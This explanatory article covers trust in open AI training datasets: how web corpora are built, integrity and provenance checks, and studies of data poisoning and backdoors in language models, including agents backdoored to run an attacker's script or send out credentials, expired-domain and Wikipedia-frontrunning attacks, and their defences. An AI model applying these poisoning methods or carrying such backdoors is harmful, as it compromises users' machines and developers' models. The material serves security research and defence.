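# Trust in Open Training Datasets: Provenance, Auditing and Supply-Chain Security

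## What an open training dataset is and what "clean" means

An open training dataset is a collection of text, images or other examples that anyone can download and use to train an AI model. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from trillions of words, most of them copied from the public web. Most groups use a collection that somebody else has built, or re-filter somebody else's raw copy of the web, rather than assemble one that large themselves. People who have never looked at the data then use the resulting models. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says machine learning spread quickly in large part because developers could share datasets, software and ready-made models. It also calls developers' trust in these shared resources a security weakness, because anyone who corrupts one can affect the products that others build on it.

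### From web page to training run

*FineWeb* is a large text dataset from Hugging Face, a company that also runs a hosting site for models and data. The dataset's description includes one sample record, a few sentences by a cook about a peanut butter and jam crème brûlée. Most web text enters a dataset in much the same way as that recipe page did.

Common Crawl, a foundation that has collected web pages since 2007, fetched the page on 15 October 2021. Its crawler is a program that visits web addresses and stores what it finds there, without anyone reading the pages first. Common Crawl now publishes a new snapshot every month, and the one for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the August crawl ran for two weeks and covered 40.2 million hosts, and that about a third of the pages were at addresses the crawler had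 never visited before.

The stored page is raw HTML, the code that a browser turns into a visible page, with menus and advertisements around the recipe. Common Crawl also offers a plain-text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues found in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) that it keeps too much of the menu text. They trained otherwise identical small models on that version and on text they had extracted from the HTML themselves, and the models trained on the extracted text did better. After extraction, 69 tokens of the recipe page remain. A token is a word or word fragment that a language model treats as one unit.

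Next, a blocklist filters out pages from malicious and adult sites, and a language classifier drops anything it scores below 0.65 for English (the recipe scored 0.95). Further rules discard documents in which, for instance, no more than 12% of lines end in punctuation, or at least two-thirds of lines are shorter than 30 characters. Penedo and colleagues chose these rules by training more small models and keeping the filters that raised benchmark scores most. The filters therefore select for useful text, but apart from the blocklist, none is designed to detect passages planted on purpose, so a tidy paragraph of English passes regardless of who wrote it.

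Then the builders remove duplicates, since the web is full of mirrors and reposts. To find near-copies, FineWeb uses a method called MinHash. The program breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 numbers from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any one group. If *s* is the share of sequences that the two have in common, the chance that they count as duplicates is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, or about 77% when *s* is 0.75 and about 5% when *s* is 0.5. This step reduces the number of near-copies but can leave more than one. Penedo and colleagues first ran it across all 96 snapshots together, which cut the data to 4 trillion tokens and barely improved the models. They then removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 15 trillion tokens after the remaining filters. A page that stayed online for years can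 therefore appear in FineWeb many times.

Dolma 3, the dataset that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built for its Olmo 3 language models, handles repetition differently. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the counts for its web portion:

| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw pages from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion |
| After rules on address, length, symbols, repetition and language | 38.8 billion |
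| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the mix for the main training stage | 3.15 billion |

The drop in the last row comes from Ai2's choice of which pages to repeat. Ai2 sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, left out many of the lower-rated ones and repeated the best up to seven times. The model may therefore have been trained on a given web page in the published pool as many as seven times or not at all.

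Finally, the builders upload the files, a user downloads them, and a training program feeds them to the model over days or weeks. The builders may also change the dataset after release. Hugging Face reprocessed 11 of FineWeb's snapshots a month after the first release because of a bug in duplicate removal. In January 2025 it added about 400 billion tokens that an error had left out, and removed some websites after a legal demand. By July 2025 the dataset had grown to 18.5 trillion tokens. Older versions stay available, but two people who say they used FineWeb may have used rather different data.

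### Index, snapshot, hosted file

Common Crawl's monthly releases are snapshot datasets, which store copies of content as it was at a given time. Everyone who downloads the August 2026 crawl should get the same bytes, even if the websites have changed since.

An index dataset contains only web addresses, and each user must download the content. The best-known example is LAION-5B, a collection for training image models. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes it as five billion image addresses, each with a caption; the images themselves would fill several hundred terabytes. Reasons to publish in this form include storage cost, privacy and copyright. However, the image at an address can change after the maintainer compiles the list. A user who downloads it months or years later may get a different image with the original caption,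 and the list includes no way to check whether the image is the same.

Other datasets are files that somebody has put on a hosting site. Alpaca is a small, influential dataset for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. According to Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023), the announcement from the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models, the team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more in the same manner. These machine-written answers have no source web pages. The team then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on the result. OpenAI's model is called the teacher and Meta's the student. The dataset is a single 21.7-megabyte file, and the software developer Simon Willison showed how to search it in a web browser.

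Some datasets combine these forms. FineWeb contains snapshot content, but users download it as hosted files, which the account's owner can replace. Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* stores web pages and scientific PDFs, but links to four other repositories for code, mathematics, research papers and encyclopedia articles. Other organisations control three of these repositories. Anyone who wants the complete pool also depends on the accounts that host the linked repositories.

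### What a developer can open

Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, distinguish three things a developer may publish. Open data means publishing the training data from every stage, including pretraining (the first and largest stage, on general text) and post-training (the later stages that turn the result into an assistant or agent). Open weights means publishing the trained model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can run and modify the model. Open pipeline means publishing the code and settings that produced the model, including the code that filtered the data.

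Developers differ in whether they open a model's weights, data and pipeline. Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 have only open weights. Spain's ALIA also has an open pipeline, but its data is closed. Zyphra's Zamba2 has open weights and data but a closed pipeline. Fully open models, such as Ai2's Olmo series, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Swiss Apertus 1.5, have all three.

Even the term "fully open" is loosely defined. Zingg and colleagues accept data as open if the developer publishes a large portion of it, so they count NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, although NVIDIA lacks the right to redistribute some of the data it used. As a weaker form of openness, they also accept a list of web addresses that lets others reconstruct most of the collection. Published data can also include text written by a closed model. One of the later training stages of Olmo 3 includes 246 million tokens of reasoning traces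 from Google's Gemini. Anyone can read those traces, but nobody outside Google can examine what Gemini was trained on.

### A poisoned cookbook

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a recipe assistant on 10,000 questions and answers from a public file. A prankster has slipped in some pairs where the question mentions a copper saucepan and the answer recommends cinnamon, whatever the dish. After training, the assistant handles ordinary questions normally, but when a question mentions a copper saucepan, it recommends cinnamon, even for fish soup.

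The prankster carried out data poisoning, which means deliberately adding or altering training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The cinnamon habit is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour the model learned in training, and the copper saucepan is its trigger, the input feature that activates it. Poisoning does not require a trigger. If the prankster had put cinnamon into answers at random, the assistant might recommend it everywhere. That would be poisoning without a backdoor, and it would be much easier to notice.

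Researchers measure such attacks by the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the behaviour the attacker wanted appears. If a tester asks 200 questions that mention the saucepan and 180 answers recommend cinnamon, the rate is 90%. The tester also needs the rate for questions that don't mention the saucepan, because many dishes call for cinnamon anyway. If the assistant recommends cinnamon in 40% of those answers, the backdoor accounts for only part of the 90%.

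### Four claims in one word

Dataset builders mostly use "clean" to describe text quality. Ettinger and colleagues use the word for their web corpus after deduplication. Hugging Face calls FineWeb clean in the same description that acknowledges a significant number of its documents could count as toxic or harmful. Both statements can be true because the processing was meant to remove clutter. In a security context, "this data is clean" can mean any of four things: that the files are the ones the publisher released, that their origin is known, that their contents are harmless, or that the developer trained the model on them.

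The easiest thing to check is whether the user's files match the publisher's. In this integrity check, the publisher computes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that in practice changes if even one character of the file changes, and the user computes it again after downloading. For an index dataset, the check has to cover the content at every address, because the images can change while the list of addresses stays the same. Carlini and colleagues point out that an image will also fail the check if a website has merely resized it. A match proves only that the user has the same data as the publisher, including any poisoned data.

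Provenance is the record of where data came from and what was done to it. For the crème brûlée text, FineWeb keeps the web address, the time of the crawl to the second and the name of the Common Crawl file that holds the original page, so anyone can compare the text with its source. For an Alpaca answer, the equivalent would be the teacher model, the seed examples and the code that generated it. Good provenance narrows down whom one has to trust, but an accurate record can still lead to a page whose author meant harm.

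Judging whether a dataset's contents are harmless requires a data audit, which is an examination of the contents themselves. At one example a minute, a person could read all of Alpaca in about 870 hours. Reading FineWeb's original 15 trillion tokens at 300 a minute, without sleep, would take about 95,000 years. Auditors of web-scale data therefore have to search with programs. These programs detect what their authors thought to describe, so they can miss text that looks ordinary in context, such as a line recommending cinnamon in a cookbook.

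Showing that a model was trained on a particular dataset requires evidence about the training run, which inspecting the dataset cannot provide. With ordinary open-source software, a user can often rebuild the program from its code and compare the two copies bit by bit. Zingg and colleagues explain that this fails for language models because two training runs on the same data almost never produce identical weights, and few organisations could afford the second run. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 processors. They note in a footnote that their published training mixes are reconstructions of the training data, which contain all the tokens from the run and list every document that contributed at least one. This is more than most developers offer, but outsiders still have to trust Ai2 that the reconstructions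 are accurate.

### Who could break the trust

Zingg and colleagues classify attackers by what they can access. Four parties matter for training data if we exclude people who only prompt a finished model and treat those who tamper with stored files separately.

| Party | What they can reach | Which claim fails |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider who posts content | Public pages, forums and code repositories that crawlers visit | The contents are not harmless, though the files match and the recorded origin is true |
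| Someone who alters hosted files | Stored copies, after the builders have finished | The files are no longer the ones the publisher released |
| An insider | Some of the data, code or weights inside an honest organisation | Potentially any of the four |
| A dishonest developer | Everything, including what the public gets to see | Potentially any of the four, above all that the model came from the published data |

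The outsider is the weakest of these attackers, controlling only a small fraction of the data and usually unable to know whether or when a crawler will collect it. Someone who alters hosted files needs access to an account or a server, although for an index dataset, controlling one of the listed addresses is enough. An insider has to get past code review and access restrictions, but can alter the data before anyone computes a hash, so that every later integrity check passes. A dishonest developer faces no such obstacle and can train on one dataset, then publish a different, harmless one.

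Finding poisoned data does not show who put it there. Zingg and colleagues note that a backdoor in published data is hard to attribute to the developer, who can always say that the crawler picked it up from a stranger's website. Because an honest developer would give the same explanation, it doesn't help identify who planted the backdoor.

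## How little poisoned data is needed and whether its effect lasts

An outside attacker who plants text on the web controls a tiny part of any large dataset. The harm this can do depends on how much poisoned text a model must be trained on to learn the behaviour the attacker wants, and on whether that behaviour lasts after the developer turns the pretrained model into an assistant.

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1%. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 100 million were poisoned. If an attacker needs a fixed percentage, bigger datasets are safer. Poisoning 0.1% of FineWeb's original 15 trillion tokens would mean getting 15 billion tokens of planted text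 past the filters.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of these eight combinations of model and dataset size, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. They ran each configuration three times with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run.

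The backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. The team measured this by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns low probability to each successive token of a text, as it does with random text. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

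The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but at none with 100. With 250, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter models, but the extra text did not protect them.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens in the largest models' training data, about one six-hundredth of the share that Zhang and colleagues had assumed. It is 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train a 600-million-parameter model.

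Charts in a summary by Anthropic, an AI developer that took part in the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, suggest why 100 poisoned documents are too few. The 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models behave normally until they have been trained on roughly 100 to 125 of them, and then their gibberish output rises steeply. A training run with only 100 ends before that rise.

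Souly and colleagues tentatively suggest that dilution matters so little because larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text around the poison.

### How constant the number is

The figure of 250 applies only to one backdoor and one way of training. More generally, the team found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs hardly changes with the amount of clean data, though it does change with other factors.

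The team tested a second backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German, on the fully open Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's developer had published saved copies from many points in training, so the team could resume training from the halfway point with poisoned data. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The attack needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. The team suspects that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, but did not test this directly.

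Dataset size also made little difference in fine-tuning, which took fewer poisoned examples. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The attack success rate for the German backdoor passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in all three. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, mattered much more. The attacker needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

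In another experiment, the backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Here Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the attack success rate (ASR), in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *β* the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*β*)

Solving the formula for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 34 when *n* is 100,000, so the attacker needs about four more examples for a hundred times as much data. According to the paper, many other formulas would fit the same points, so it would be unwise to use this one for datasets far outside that range.

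More elaborate behaviour seems to need more poison. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent, a model that can run commands on a computer, to send away the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. The attacker here is the model's publisher, who controls all the fine-tuning data. The 161 runs varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and the backdoor counted as installed if it worked in at least 90% of trials. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, success depended largely on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

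The balance of clean and poisoned examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. Where the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. Only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit where poisoned examples were the majority. A publisher who adds too much poisoned data therefore gets a model that also steals credentials when the trigger is absent, which a tester can notice without knowing the trigger.

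It is unknown how far the pretraining result extends to the largest models. At a fixed model size, Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean text only fourfold, up to 40 tokens per parameter. Training a 13-billion-parameter model once on all of FineWeb's original release would use more than 1,100 tokens per parameter, and 250 poisoned documents would be about 0.000003% of the data. The trend may well hold at that ratio, but the study tested nothing close to it. Anthropic's summary also says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in bigger models or for more harmful behaviour.

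The same summary plays down how much the finding helps an attacker, on the grounds that the main obstacle was always getting a page into the dataset, and anyone who could guarantee that for one page could simply make the page longer. This is a fair point about a targeted attack on a known source. It applies less well to an attacker who spreads text widely and hopes that some of it gets through, because that attacker now has a low and fairly definite number of documents to aim for.

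### Why clean data sometimes fails to dilute the poison

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) gives a mathematical account of when dilution works. The theory covers how much worse a model gets at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share of its data, *ε*, grows. It does not cover whether backdoors succeed, so it applies to the 250 documents only by analogy.

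Halder and colleagues trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on increasingly poisoned data. Perplexity on clean text rose roughly as *ε*^*a*, where *ε* is the poisoned share of the data and *a* was usually not a whole number. This is odd, because simple reasoning gives *a* = 2. A small amount of poison shifts the weights by a distance proportional to *ε*, and because the error curve is flat at the best possible weights, the error grows with the square of that distance. They prove that any sufficiently smooth model of training behaves this way, then construct a less smooth one that they can solve exactly.

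In this model, a learner estimates many separate quantities, and each training example carries information about just one of them. A few clean examples are extremely large and informative. The chance that an example's size exceeds *t* is *t*^(−*q*), so a smaller *q* means more extreme examples. The learner cuts off everything above a limit *τ*. A higher limit preserves more of the clean information but also gives each poisoned example more influence. The best limit balances these two effects and depends on how much clean data there is per quantity.

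Suppose that clean data is scarce, with only a handful of examples for each quantity. A poisoned example that lands on one of them has almost nothing to outweigh it and causes an error of order *τ*². The poisoned share then determines only how many quantities are hit. With constants *K* and *C*, the total damage is

*Kτ*^(−*q*) + *Cετ*²

and at the best limit it is proportional to *ε*^(*q*/(*q*+2)).

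Now suppose that clean data is ample. Every quantity has many clean examples and many poisoned ones, which average out, so the poison shifts each estimate by only about *ετ*. With constants *A* and *B*, the damage is proportional to

(*Aτ*^(−(*q*−1)) + *Bετ*)²

and at the best limit to *ε*^(2−2/*q*).

For *q* = 2, the exponent is 1 when clean data is ample and ½ when it is scarce. If a developer cuts the poisoned share to a hundredth of its original level, the damage also falls to a hundredth when clean data is ample, but only to a tenth when it is scarce.

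A secret trigger phrase resembles an extreme case of scarcity. No clean document contains the phrase, so nothing in the dataset contradicts what the poison teaches about it, and adding another trillion clean tokens would not change that. This would explain why a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the dataset. It also fits the case of the credential-stealing agent, where clean and poisoned examples both taught the agent how to handle everyday requests and the ratio between them mattered. Halder and colleagues do not prove either explanation. Their exact results hold for the simplified model, and they say that extending them to real language models rests on assumptions that still need testing, especially when the poisoned share is very small.

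### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor at the end of pretraining. Developers train a model further before releasing it to the public, and all of that training may use only clean data.

Further pretraining on clean data weakens a backdoor slowly. After the German backdoor had reached almost perfect success, the team continued pretraining Pythia on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The success rate fell at a pace that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data, but they could not explain this dependence. In fine-tuning, the order of the data mattered a great deal. When all the poisoned examples came first and about 100,000 clean ones followed, the backdoor almost disappeared.

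Post-training can weaken a backdoor much faster if it happens to address the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues wrote a small set of German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. A hundred of these examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and the full set brought it close to zero in Pythia. The test favours the defender, though, because the examples trained directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer unaware of the backdoor would have no reason to write them. Souly and colleagues say they have not demonstrated an attack that lasts through realistic post-training.

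Zhang and colleagues had looked at exactly this question a year earlier, with four planted behaviours at the 0.1% rate. They gave their models two kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of the four behaviours were still measurable afterwards:

- producing gibberish after a trigger, in up to 100% of cases
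- repeating the user's private prompt after a trigger
- preferring one product or false claim over another, without any trigger

The fourth, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, did not last. It was also the only one that the safety examples in post-training directly opposed. Post-training therefore appears to remove what it trains against and leave much of the rest in place, so it may not protect a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted.

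The gibberish backdoor lasted through post-training even when poison made up only 0.001% of the data. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that is a million tokens, a little over twice what Souly and colleagues needed to install their backdoor. The two teams wrote their poison in different formats, so the numbers are only roughly comparable. But for this simple behaviour, making a backdoor last through post-training does not take vastly more poison than installing it.

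### A backdoor in a command-line agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to plant a backdoor far more dangerous than one that produces gibberish. It would make an agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it on the user's machine. The attacker can change the script at any time, even after the model is in use.

Their attacker can only add text to the pretraining data. The team pretrained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, with up to 0.1% poisoned data. They then trained each model to act as an agent that carries out tasks by typing commands. This post-training used no poisoned data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and finally reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for each command-line task it solved.

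The attack used two types of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker has to place somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after poisoning the data.

At 0.1% poison, the 4-billion-parameter agent reached a success rate of 92.7% with the file paths and 10.5% with the rare string. These figures need some care. For each test request the team ran the agent 32 times, and counted the request as a success if the agent issued the malicious command at least once. They argue that this is the right measure for an attacker, who gets many chances with a widely used agent and needs only one. The chance that a single attempt goes wrong is much lower:

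| Model size | File path, any of 32 attempts | File path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rare string works much better on some requests than on others. If every request carried the same 1.8% risk per attempt, the agent would issue the command at least once in 32 attempts on about 44% of requests (1 − (1 − 0.018)³²). It did so on only 10.5%, so the successes are concentrated in a minority of requests.

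Even the single-attempt rate for file paths is alarming, since the agent would run the attacker's script about half the time. Clean post-training did not reduce it. Counted over 32 attempts, the rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Unpoisoned models never issued the command. The poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and did as well as the clean models on ordinary tasks.

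How the attacker wrote the poison made a large difference. Some documents imitated conversations in which an assistant reacts to the trigger, as Zhang and colleagues had done. Others were ordinary technical prose that stated the link between trigger and command as fact. With the imitated conversations, the 4-billion-parameter agent reached only 3.2% for file paths and 0.0% for the rare string. Hu and colleagues think that clean training easily overwrites a habit of response but leaves a false belief in place because nothing in the clean data contradicts it.

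The attack nearly disappears at lower doses. The team tried 250 documents in five runs across the three sizes, and the finished agents never issued the command. This conflicts less with Souly and colleagues' result than it seems to, because 250 documents averaging about 200 tokens contain only 50,000 tokens, about an eighth of the dose that produced gibberish. A better comparison is the run with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens. In that run, the 4-billion-parameter agent responded to the rare string at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests, and in 0.07% of single attempts. So with a similar amount of poisoned text, Souly and colleagues got reliable gibberish before post-training, while this team got a barely detectable agent backdoor after it.

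These runs also don't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the dataset matters for such an attack. With 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare string, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, each trained on a dataset matched to its size. Each size had only one run, and the random seed probably explains much of the difference.

### Do larger models resist poison better?

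In the table above, attack success rises with model size for both triggers, and Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend. It also estimates how much planted text would reach a finished dataset.

They planted a preference for one of two rivals: a car brand, an aircraft maker or a vaccine maker. There was no trigger. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on web text from Dolma 3, at about 40 tokens per parameter. Afterwards the team checked how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's choice than to the same answer with the names swapped. They repeated the test after clean instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on chat and safety examples. With 0.1% poison,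 the preference exceeded that of an unpoisoned model by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Model size | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Because the poisoned share was fixed, the largest model was trained on 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest (about 52 million against 2.6 million), but it still kept less of the preference. The trend is weaker at lower poisoning rates. At 0.001%, the smallest model kept about 60% of a very small effect and the largest about 20%. With only 20 test questions for each pair of rivals, a difference of a point or two means little.

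The obvious explanation is that the two teams planted different kinds of behaviour. Instruction tuning uses thousands of ordinary questions with balanced answers, and questions about car brands are of the same kind. Clean training therefore affects the preference somewhat directly, and a larger model may learn more from it. The file paths presumably never come up in clean post-training, so it can do little to correct how the model responds to them.

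Other results fit this explanation only in part. Graf and colleagues took their three pairs of rivals from Zhang and colleagues, who had planted the same kind of preference. In Zhang and colleagues' work, the preference was still present after post-training in a model with 7 billion parameters, five times the size at which Graf and colleagues found it nearly gone. A trigger also does not guarantee that a backdoor will last in larger models. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a triggered backdoor planted by one fine-tuning method kept up to 91% of its effect through further fine-tuning in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 4% in one with 1.5 billion. A backdoor planted by editing the weights directly lasted better in larger models but worked only about half the time.

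The training set-ups differ too. Hu and colleagues trained every model on 100 billion tokens, which is 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest. Their larger models therefore also had less text relative to their size, and either the size or the smaller share of text could explain the higher success rates. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio of tokens to parameters constant. The two studies overlap only between 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters, where the agent results vary widely between runs. Just above that range, the 1.7-billion-parameter agent's results with the file paths ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across three seeds.

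The kind of attack probably explains part of the disagreement, but the evidence does not isolate its effect. For now, developers have no good reason to rely on model size for protection. Larger models resisted the mild preference and one of the fine-tuned backdoors better, but those results come from models of at most 1.5 billion parameters, while the agent backdoor grew stronger at every step up to 4 billion. Planting both behaviours in the same models, with the same post-training and several seeds, would separate the explanations. This would not take much compute by the field's standards, since Hu and colleagues pretrained one of the 4-billion-parameter models in four and a half days on 16 processors.

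## How outsiders get material into a dataset before it is published

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. If 250 documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, an outsider's main difficulty is getting them into the dataset. Carlini and colleagues described two attacks that remove most of the guesswork, because some dataset publishers reveal which web addresses their users will download or when a snapshot will be taken. Graf and colleagues studied the cruder approach of posting comments on a great many websites and hoping that some end up in the dataset.

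### Taking over a listed address

In split-view poisoning, the maintainer of an index dataset sees harmless content when compiling the list, but later users get something else from the same address. An attacker can do this cheaply by buying expired domain names. Domains are leased, so anyone can take one over after its owner stops paying. The new owner controls what all future downloads receive for the listed images on that domain, but can't change the captions, which are stored in the list itself.

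In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten image datasets and checked which had expired and were for sale. An attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each dataset. (An updated table in the paper's 2024 revision has slightly lower figures, from 0.01% to 0.61%.) For LAION-400M, an index of about 408 million images, control of 0.01% of the images, or about 40,000, would have cost $60 a year.

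Older datasets tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed. Expired domains hosted 6.5% of the images in PubFig (2010), but only 0.3% of those in the English part of LAION-5B (2022). Even on the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of it, because its builders had spent nearly a year collecting the addresses and some domains had lapsed in that time.

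The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain changes hands. To find out whether people still downloaded them, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images on those domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. More than 800 downloads in six months met both conditions. The team answered each request with an error message, whereas an attacker would have sent an image.

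They also tested, on their own copy of LAION-400M, what an attacker could do by changing only the images and leaving the captions alone. In one test, they tried to make a trained model mislabel a picture. To get a picture labelled as an apple, for instance, they used it to replace 1,000 images whose captions mentioned apples. This worked for 60% of the targets. In a second test, they replaced images whose captions the index had marked as unsafe, and a safety filter then blocked a harmless picture in about 90% of cases. Each attack altered only 0.00025% of the dataset.

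The team found no sign that anyone had actually done this. They searched for domains that had changed owner since a dataset's release and now served different images. Conceptual Captions 3M had one, which belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every image. They found none in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand of the more than four million domains where at least one image had changed.

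After the team warned them, the maintainers of six of the datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes of the images, so that downloaders can detect a swapped picture. The six are Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool behind about three quarters of the requests they had logged. But as of 2024 the check was optional, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper (MMC4, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes. There seems to be no later survey, so it is unclear how many people who download these datasets today are protected.

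### Editing just before a snapshot

Split-view poisoning doesn't work on a snapshot dataset, because users receive stored copies of the pages. Such a dataset can still be poisoned by frontrunning, in which an attacker makes a malicious edit shortly before the snapshot so that it is captured before anyone removes it. Moderators may correct the live page minutes later, but the malicious version stays in the dataset permanently.

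Wikipedia is the obvious target, since anyone can edit it and many developers train on its official snapshots. Carlini and colleagues found that English Wikipedia made these snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Each one took nearly a day and covered the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. An attacker could therefore use the previous snapshot to predict when the next one would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes.

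A malicious edit misses the snapshot if it is made too late, or so early that somebody reverts it first. For each article, the team estimated the chance that the edit would survive until the snapshot, counting it as zero if the edit came too late, and then averaged over all articles. They took the reversal times from 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, in which about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. With the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would have ended up in the snapshot. The team made no edits themselves.

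The 6.5% figure leaves out the rate limits and bans that would stop anyone from editing Wikipedia on a large scale, so an attacker is unlikely to poison that much of the encyclopedia. On the other hand, it allows only one attempt per article and relies on edits that somebody eventually reverted. A subtle falsehood that no one notices would have a better chance of ending up in the dataset.

Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages the team analysed, 22 were more vulnerable than English. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small edition takes less time to copy, so the timing is more predictable, and developers of models for smaller languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

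### Timing defences

Both of the defences that Carlini and colleagues propose against frontrunning force the attacker's edit to survive for longer.

The first defense is to copy the articles in random order. An attacker who can't predict when an article will be copied has to keep the edit in place for the whole snapshot. English Wikipedia's editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism. If the snapshot is spread evenly over 24 hours, an edit that lasts 2.5 hours has about a 10% chance of being copied (2.5 ÷ 24), so roughly 90% of the targeted articles are copied without the malicious edit.

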